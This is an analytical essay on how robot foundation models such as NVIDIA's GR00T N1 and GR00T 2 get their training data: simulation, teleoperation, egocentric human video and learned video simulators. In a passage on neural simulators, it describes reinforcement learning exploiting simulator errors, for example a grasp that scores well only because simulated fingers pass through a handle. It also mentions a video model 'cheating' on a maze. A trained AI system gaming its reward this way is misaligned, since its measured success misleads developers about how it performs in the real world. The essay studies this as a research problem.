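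In November 2024, a few weeks after the DexMimicGen paper, Fan predicted that most of the high-quality tokens for robot models would come from simulation. Two months earlier he had seemed more cautious, telling Sequoia Capital that robots would need three kinds of data with different weaknesses. Internet video is varied but has no actions. Simulation has actions and is "basically infinite", but its physics, visuals and range of situations fall short of the real world. Teleoperation has none of these problems but is expensive.

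The two statements are compatible, because most of the tokens could come from simulation while the rest remained indispensable. But the prediction is then mainly about volume, which is the easy part to achieve. Projects with very large simulated worlds can also still rely heavily on people. *RoboCasa365* (2026), the successor to RoboCasa, has 2,500 kitchens and offers over 1,600 hours of generated demonstrations and more than 600 hours of human ones, a ratio of less than three to one.

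### GR00T N1

GR00T N1, which came out in March 2025, put all three kinds of data into one model. It takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and produces movements for the robot. Its training data shows how far Fan's own group had got towards his prediction four months after he made it:

| Data | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots, recorded by several laboratories | 3,289 | 39% |
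| Egocentric video (filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task) | 2,517 | 30% |
| Physics simulation | 1,743 | 21% |
| Generated video of robots | 827 | 10% |

Synthetic data made up about 31% of the hours. NVIDIA's publicity gave a larger figure for the simulated part, saying that 780,000 trajectories, equivalent to 6,500 hours of human demonstrations, were generated in 11 hours. That total includes data for later training on particular tasks. The 6,500-hour figure implies 30 seconds per trajectory, but the 540,000 trajectories in the first stage average about 12 seconds, so the figure may measure the time people would have needed rather than the length of the recordings.

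The benefit of the synthetic data is less clear than its quantity. NVIDIA states that adding it to the real data improved GR00T N1's performance by 40% over real data alone, but doesn't name the tasks or the measure. The paper gives more specific results for generated video. When the researchers fine-tuned the model for eight tasks on a physical humanoid, using a tenth of the available demonstrations, adding 100 generated videos per task raised the average success rate by 5.8 percentage points. In simulated kitchens, the gain was 4.2 to 8.8 points.

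The paper has no such test for physics simulation. On the humanoid, GR00T N1 did much better than a standard imitation method trained only on the task demonstrations (76.8% against 46.4%), but it was also a different kind of model and had trained on thousands of hours of other data, most of it real. Training the same model without the 1,743 simulated hours would have been the most direct test of Fan's claim in his own laboratory.

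### The sim-to-real gap

The main objection to simulated data is the sim-to-real gap, the drop in performance when a skill learned in simulation is tried on a physical robot. Fan accepts that there will always be a gap. A simulator has to calculate the forces wherever a finger touches an object, and a small error in friction can determine whether a mug stays in the hand. Cloth and liquids are harder to simulate because their shape changes as the robot handles them. NVIDIA acknowledges that photorealistic scenes also take considerable time and expertise to build. It offers a model that makes simulated images more realistic from a text prompt, which it says cuts the work from hours to minutes.

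In 2024, Fan's answer to the inaccuracy of simulators was to train robots in many of them at once. In this method, called domain randomisation, a robot practises in thousands of simulations that differ in properties such as gravity, friction and weight. If it can cope with 10,000 of them, Fan told Sequoia Capital, "our real physical world is just the 10,001st virtual simulation". The argument holds only if real conditions fall within the range of the simulations, and if that range is very wide, a single controller may not be able to handle all of it.

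In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to choose the range. First they ran Eureka again, but told GPT-4 to include safety terms in the reward so that the robot wouldn't learn to strain its motors. Next they changed one physical property at a time to find the values at which the resulting controller still worked. GPT-4 then chose which properties to randomise, and by how much, within those limits. It produced 16 sets of ranges, and the researchers trained controllers on all 16 and tested them on a real four-legged robot. The target was to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second.

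| How the controller trained in simulation | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Original Eureka reward, no randomisation | 0 |
| DrEureka reward, no randomisation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka reward, widest workable ranges | 1.43 |
| DrEureka reward, GPT-4's ranges (average of 16) | 1.66 |
| Reward and ranges designed by people | 1.32 |

The first row shows that a reward that works very well in simulation can produce a robot that doesn't walk at all, which is a reason for caution about Eureka's earlier results. More surprisingly, the second row shows that most of the improvement came from a reward that discouraged extreme movements, before any physics was randomised. Randomising the physics then added 0.45 metres per second, and the widest randomisation ranges did worse than GPT-4's narrower ones.

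DrEureka also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, which the simulator couldn't model accurately because the ball is soft and bouncy. The real robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory, with a loose strap in case it fell, and for over four minutes in an outdoor test. So randomised physics can sometimes make up for physics that the simulator lacks. But neither this robot nor the robot hand in DrEureka's other main experiment, which turned a cube, used cameras. A household robot has to find a particular cup among other objects and pick it up, so it can be affected by errors in the simulated images as well as the simulated forces.

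For tasks of that kind, researchers more often train on simulated and real data together, which they call co-training. *HyperSim* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as

L = αLₛ + (1 − α)Lᵣ

Lₛ and Lᵣ are the errors in imitating the simulated and the real demonstrations, and α is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated set. If α is 1, the robot trains only on simulated data. In practice α is slightly below 1, which gives the real data more influence than its share of the data would. For example, with 10,000 simulated trajectories, 100 real ones of the same length and an α of 0.9, each real trajectory turns up about 11 times as often as each simulated one. The real examples anchor the training, much as the original human text did in the experiments on model collapse.

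*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) tested this on a robot arm and a humanoid, and found that adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by 38% on average, even when the simulation differed noticeably from the real set-up. According to NVIDIA, the advantage over training on real data alone held even with 400 real demonstrations. This is the strongest evidence from the period that simulated data helps physical robots with tasks that depend on vision. It supports the mixed strategy in Fan's interview rather than simulation alone, which often takes substantial human effort to transfer to the real world, according to the same paper.

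A developer with a fixed budget would still want to know how many extra real demonstrations would have given the same 38%. If a few dozen would have been enough, an afternoon of teleoperation might cost less than building the simulation. If it would have taken thousands, Fan's case is very strong. The comparison probably depends on the task, since a simulated kitchen can be reused for many tasks, unlike a simulation of a single unusual machine.

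### From built scenes to generated video

In 2024 Fan told Sequoia Capital that video generators might provide "a data-driven simulation", which learns physics and appearance from recordings. In *The Physical Turing Test*, a talk Sequoia published in May 2025, he presented NVIDIA's roadmap as a move from hand-built simulators towards generated video. The test in the title is whether someone looking at the result of a physical chore can tell if a person or a robot did it.

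GR00T N1 had used an early version of the idea. The researchers fine-tuned a video generator on their 88 hours of teleoperation, then gave it a starting image and a new instruction, and it generated a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. A second model, trained on real recordings, estimated the movements between frames to supply the actions the video lacked. Nobody had to build a scene, and the generator could show things that are very hard to simulate, such as small objects tumbling out of a mesh cup.

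Generating video was much slower, though. One second of video took two minutes on a GPU, and the 827 hours took about 105,000 GPU-hours. Speed seems to have been less of an obstacle than collecting data by hand. NVIDIA's *Enhance Robot Learning with Synthetic Trajectory Data Generated by World Foundation Models* reports that the company used generated data to develop the next version, GR00T N1.5, in 36 hours, compared with the nearly three months that manual collection would have taken.

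Generated video is also harder to check. MimicGen can test in the simulator whether the mug ended up in the right place. For GR00T N1, the researchers had a commercial AI model judge from eight frames of each generated video whether the robot had followed the instruction. A video in which the fingers go slightly through the cup could easily pass that check, and the paper lists violations of the laws of physics among the problems its synthetic data still had.

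## Human video and learned simulators, 2026

### Fan's talk in April 2026

Egocentric video made up 30% of the training hours for GR00T N1. A year later, Fan expected it to make up nearly all of the training data. *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) summarises the talk, known as "Robotics' End Game", that Fan gave at Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent conference in April 2026. Fan's plan for robots copies the history of language models. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of video how the physical world changes from moment to moment. It then learns to control a particular robot from a much smaller set of recordings that include actions. After that it practises by reinforcement learning, mostly in simulators.

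Fan predicted that teleoperation would shrink to a negligible share of the data within a year or two. In practice, he said, a robot records for only about three hours a day. People wearing cameras can record while they do their ordinary work, and he thought they could produce 10 million hours of video within a year.

This is hard to reconcile with Fan's 2024 prediction that most high-quality tokens for robot models would come from simulation. He didn't limit that prediction to one stage of training, and most of the stored data goes into pretraining. Egocentric video isn't synthetic, because people have to record it.

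The more charitable reading is that Fan only changed which data he would use at each stage of training. He already wanted internet video alongside simulation in 2024, and reinforcement learning can generate huge amounts of experience. For example, 4,000 simulated robots running at real-time speed would produce 400,000 hours in about four days. But, as with Eureka, the attempts aren't kept after the training run and many are failures, so they hardly count as high-quality tokens. Fan seems to have changed his mind about pretraining and kept his view of the later stage. The new plan is also closer to what worked for DeepSeek's R1, which learned first from human text and then from its own checked attempts.

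### Learning from human hands

Fan's main evidence for human video came from his own group. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a robot model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video from homes, shops, workshops and factories. One robot recording three usable hours a day would need about 19 years to match that. But a hundred robots would need only about 70 days, and the video also took many people to record. The bigger advantage is probably that nobody has to buy a robot or pay someone to steer it.

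Software has to estimate the motor commands that the video lacks. For each frame, it works out how the camera moved and where 21 points on the hand are. If W₀ is the wrist's pose at the start of a short stretch of video and Wₜ is its pose a moment later, the model learns to predict

ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

This is the wrist's movement relative to where it started, so it doesn't depend on how the person's head moved. The software also converts the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The action labels are therefore computed from human footage.

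Two smaller stages follow. In the first, people and a robot do the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras, which adds about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. In the second, the model trains on usually 100 teleoperated demonstrations of the task it will have to do.

To measure the effect of scale, Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video and skipped the 54-hour stage. They tested how well each model predicted hand movements in videos it hadn't seen, using the mean squared error as the loss, and fitted the formula

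L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The fit is nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.9983 (1 would mean every point lies on the line). The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative loss above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The loss then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by another 0.002. Over the same range, the average score on five real-robot tasks, with credit for partial completion, rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

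The line can't continue indefinitely, because it would reach zero at roughly 3 million hours, fewer than Fan's 10 million. The published coefficients are rounded, so the crossing point could be several times higher or lower. Zheng and colleagues saw no levelling off up to 20,000 hours and didn't extrapolate further.

The 4 hours of robot data, about 0.02% of the total, also mattered more than their share suggests. In one test, the model got a single robot demonstration of a new task, plus 100 human demonstrations. It folded a shirt in 88% of trials and unscrewed bottle caps in 55%. Models failed if their training left out either the large body of human video or the small matched dataset. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human video amplifies robot data rather than replacing it, which is a weaker claim than Fan's forecast about teleoperation.

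Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is sceptical that data alone will be enough. He puts robotics 100,000 years behind in data, according to 雷峰网's article on his appearance at the robotics conference ICRA 2026, *UC Berkeley Ken Goldberg 教授：具身数据规模落后十万年，你仍然相信数据万能吗？* Fan's 10 million hours are about 1,140 years, roughly 1% of that gap. The comparison is loose, because a robot doesn't learn the same things from an hour of video as from an hour's worth of text. But if Goldberg is roughly right, robots will need conventional engineering as well as data.

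### Predicting video and movement together

Fan also wanted to change the model that learns from this video. GR00T N1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes a language model that can interpret images and adds a part that produces movements. Fan complained that most of a VLA's parameters serve language, so it's good at "knowledge and nouns" and much worse at "physics and verbs". He wanted to replace VLAs with world action models, which start from a video generator and predict future video and the robot's movements together.

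His group's first prominent example was DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe as splitting the problem into two factors:

p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past, video)

"Past" stands for the instruction, the robot's current position and what its cameras have recorded so far. The first factor is an ordinary video prediction. The second is a prediction of which movements would produce that video. Fan's group had used a separate model for each step to make synthetic training data for GR00T N1. DreamZero does both in one network of 14 billion parameters while the robot is working. After each short burst of movement, real camera images replace the predicted ones, so errors in the predicted video don't accumulate. Ye and colleagues made the system 38 times faster, enough to produce about seven bursts of movement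 a second.

DreamZero trained on about 500 hours of real robot data, in addition to the web video already used to train its generator. In new tasks and surroundings, it made more than twice as much progress on average as the best VLAs Ye and colleagues tested. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or another robot doing the unfamiliar tasks, without action labels, improved its results on those tasks by a relative 42%. Its weak point is the video prediction. As Fan put it, "If the video hallucinates, the action fails."

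A later comparison was much less favorable. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a real robot arm without extra training for the tasks. One was π0.5, a VLA from the rival company Physical Intelligence. According to Ye and colleagues, the company gets its robots to work in new places by collecting teleoperation data in hundreds of environments.

| Real-robot task | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | DreamZero |
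|---|---|---|---|
| Serve fruits | 72% | 40% | 8% |
| Cup in bowl | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Marker in cup | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Clear table | 40% | 8% | 16% |

π0.5 won or tied on every task, with an average of 76% against 57% for GR00T N1.7 and 53% for DreamZero. Since the researchers were mostly from NVIDIA, and Fan was one of them, they had no reason to favour it. The models differ in too many ways for the result to settle which kind of data is best, but it does suggest that Fan was early in declaring VLAs dead.

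### Computing power as data

For the reinforcement-learning stage, Fan proposed two kinds of simulator. One uses conventional physics in scenes reconstructed from photographs or video. The other is a neural simulator, a video model that takes a robot's actions as input and generates what its camera would see next, without any hand-written physics. Fan summarised the idea as "Compute now equals environment now equals data." If both kinds of simulator work, a developer can use GPU time to create environments where a robot can practise, and use that practice as training data.

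His group's neural simulator, DreamDojo, also starts from human video, 44,711 hours of it. As in EgoScale, the video lacks motor commands, but Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) solved this differently in *DreamDojo*. One network compresses the change between two consecutive frames into 32 numbers. Another network has to rebuild the second frame from the first frame and those numbers, so the numbers have to capture whatever moved. The simulator learns to predict video from the current frame and the 32 numbers. The researchers then fine-tune it on recordings of a particular robot, with that robot's real commands in place of the numbers.

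A faster version of DreamDojo generates 10.81 frames a second on one GPU. The robot recordings have about 10 frames a second, so one GPU-hour produces roughly an hour of experience. GR00T N1's generated videos took about 127 GPU-hours per hour of video, so the computation needed for this kind of data fell a lot in a year. Conventional simulators still need far less computation if Fan's figure of 10,000 times real time is right.

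The formula depends on an accurate simulator, and Fan admits that video models are sometimes inaccurate. He called the mistakes of Veo 3, a video model, "physics slop" and said that "if you're not looking, geometry is optional". The model learned a fair amount of physics from footage, but it sometimes cheats when solving a maze.

Such mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning than in a video for people to watch. A robot's score in a simulator is its real score plus the simulator's error, and training increases the total. Suppose a careful grasp works 70% of the time both in simulation and in reality. A sloppy grasp works 95% of the time in simulation, because the simulated fingers can pass through the handle, but 5% of the time in reality. Reinforcement learning will choose the sloppy grasp. More computing power can make this worse, since a longer search has more chances to find an error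 that raises the score. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because its simulator used the actual rules of Go.

Gao and colleagues found that success rates in DreamDojo very closely tracked those in reality. They took several versions of one robot model from different points in its training, had each pack fruit into a bag in 20 arrangements, and repeated the trials in the simulator. The real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 means that the rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line. However, they tested only one task, and the robot model had learned by imitation rather than by practising inside DreamDojo, so it had no chance to learn the simulator's weaknesses.

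DreamDojo also tends to overestimate success, which is the dangerous direction for errors. Gao and colleagues report that its success rates are often higher than the real ones because it has trouble generating subtle failures. It also does poorly on unusual movements such as slapping, and reinforcement learning tries many of these. They suggest adding recordings of robots' own attempts to the training data, which would probably help but would also require more time on physical robots.

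Using DreamDojo to choose between plans looks safer. Gao and colleagues had five versions of a robot model propose actions, simulated the results, and had another network pick the most promising. The success rate was nearly twice that of choosing at random. There is less room to exploit the simulator's mistakes when it is only used to rank a few reasonable suggestions. But the researchers didn't use DreamDojo for reinforcement learning, which is its role in Fan's formula, so their work left the strongest version of the formula largely untested.

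### Simulators built from video

Vedder agrees with Fan that robots should learn first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation, but he would use traditional simulators built from real scenes for the reinforcement learning. SimFoundry builds such scenes from a single video. It separates the objects, makes a 3D model of each, and uses a general-purpose AI model to estimate properties such as mass and friction. A physics engine then settles the objects into stable positions. This takes about five minutes per object. SimFoundry can also generate "digital cousins", variations with differently shaped objects, new layouts or new tasks.

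Ranawaka and colleagues compared simulated and real success rates on seven tasks and found an average correlation of 0.911. The correlations for individual tasks ranged from 0.810 to 0.995, and three of them were calculated from only three robot models each. Even when the correlation is high, simulated and real success rates can differ. On a dish-stacking task, one model succeeded in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. SimFoundry is therefore much more useful for deciding which of two robot models is better than for predicting whether either is good enough to use.

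Ranawaka and colleagues got mixed results from training on simulated data. On a task that involved putting away a marker, the real-world success rate was 24% with simulated data alone, 60% with real data alone and 92% with both. In another experiment, they started from ten human demonstrations per task, generated more demonstrations of 13 tasks in one cluttered scene, and fine-tuned a version of π0.5 on them. Its real-world success rate rose from 28% to 46% on those tasks but stayed at 26% on seven tasks outside the simulated set.

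### GR00T 2

On 9 November 2026, NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a world action model, at the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, mentions 100,000 hours of human video in its training data, but that is only the part NVIDIA has released publicly. 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, gives the full pretraining mix, which is very different from GR00T N1's:

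| Pretraining data | GR00T N1 (2025) | GR00T 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Egocentric human video | 2,517 hours (30%) | 403,000 hours (92%) |
| Real robots | 3,289 hours (39%) | 23,500 hours (5%) |
| Demonstrations with handheld grippers | none listed | 10,000 hours (2%) |
| Physics simulation and generated video | 2,570 hours (31%) | none listed |

Fan's forecast about human video came true at his own company within seven months. His forecast about teleoperation held only for its share of the data, because the number of robot hours grew sevenfold. A single robot working three hours a day would need more than 21 years to record 23,500 hours. The synthetic share of the listed data fell from about a third to zero, although his 2024 prediction implied it would be the largest.

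NVIDIA tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the target robot hadn't done before. Without any demonstrations of the task, it completed 40 of the 50 at least once, but its average success rate was only 40%. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. According to 易, five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of data. If outsiders can reproduce this, it will be a strong argument that teleoperation can become a small final step. They had little opportunity to try by the end of November, because NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights in December.

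A controlled experiment on 72 real-robot tasks also gives fairly direct evidence that the human video helped. Average progress rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video increased. The simulated data in GR00T N1 lacked this kind of test.

Simulation had moved to the later stage, as Fan said it would. Alongside GR00T 2, NVIDIA released Isaac Lab 3.0, a program for training robots in simulation, with a library for applying reinforcement learning to pretrained models. It works with Newton, a physics engine that can handle cables and cloth. On one test of hand skills, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times faster than the previous version with an older engine. Another new tool turns human video into simulated robot demonstrations. Docca reports that the company MicroAGI is using reinforcement learning in these simulators to teach GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables, but gives no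 success rate. These tools use conventional physics, so they support Fan's case for simulation more than his case for neural simulators.

In his CoRL talk, Fan joked that winter was coming for robotics researchers because general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now control robots directly. He ended by announcing summer because of GR00T 2. The joke bears on his argument about data, since robots may need less specialised training data of any kind if general models can control them well enough. Speed is still a large obstacle. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a set of robot tasks called RoboLab-120 but took 18.56 seconds to make each decision, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second.
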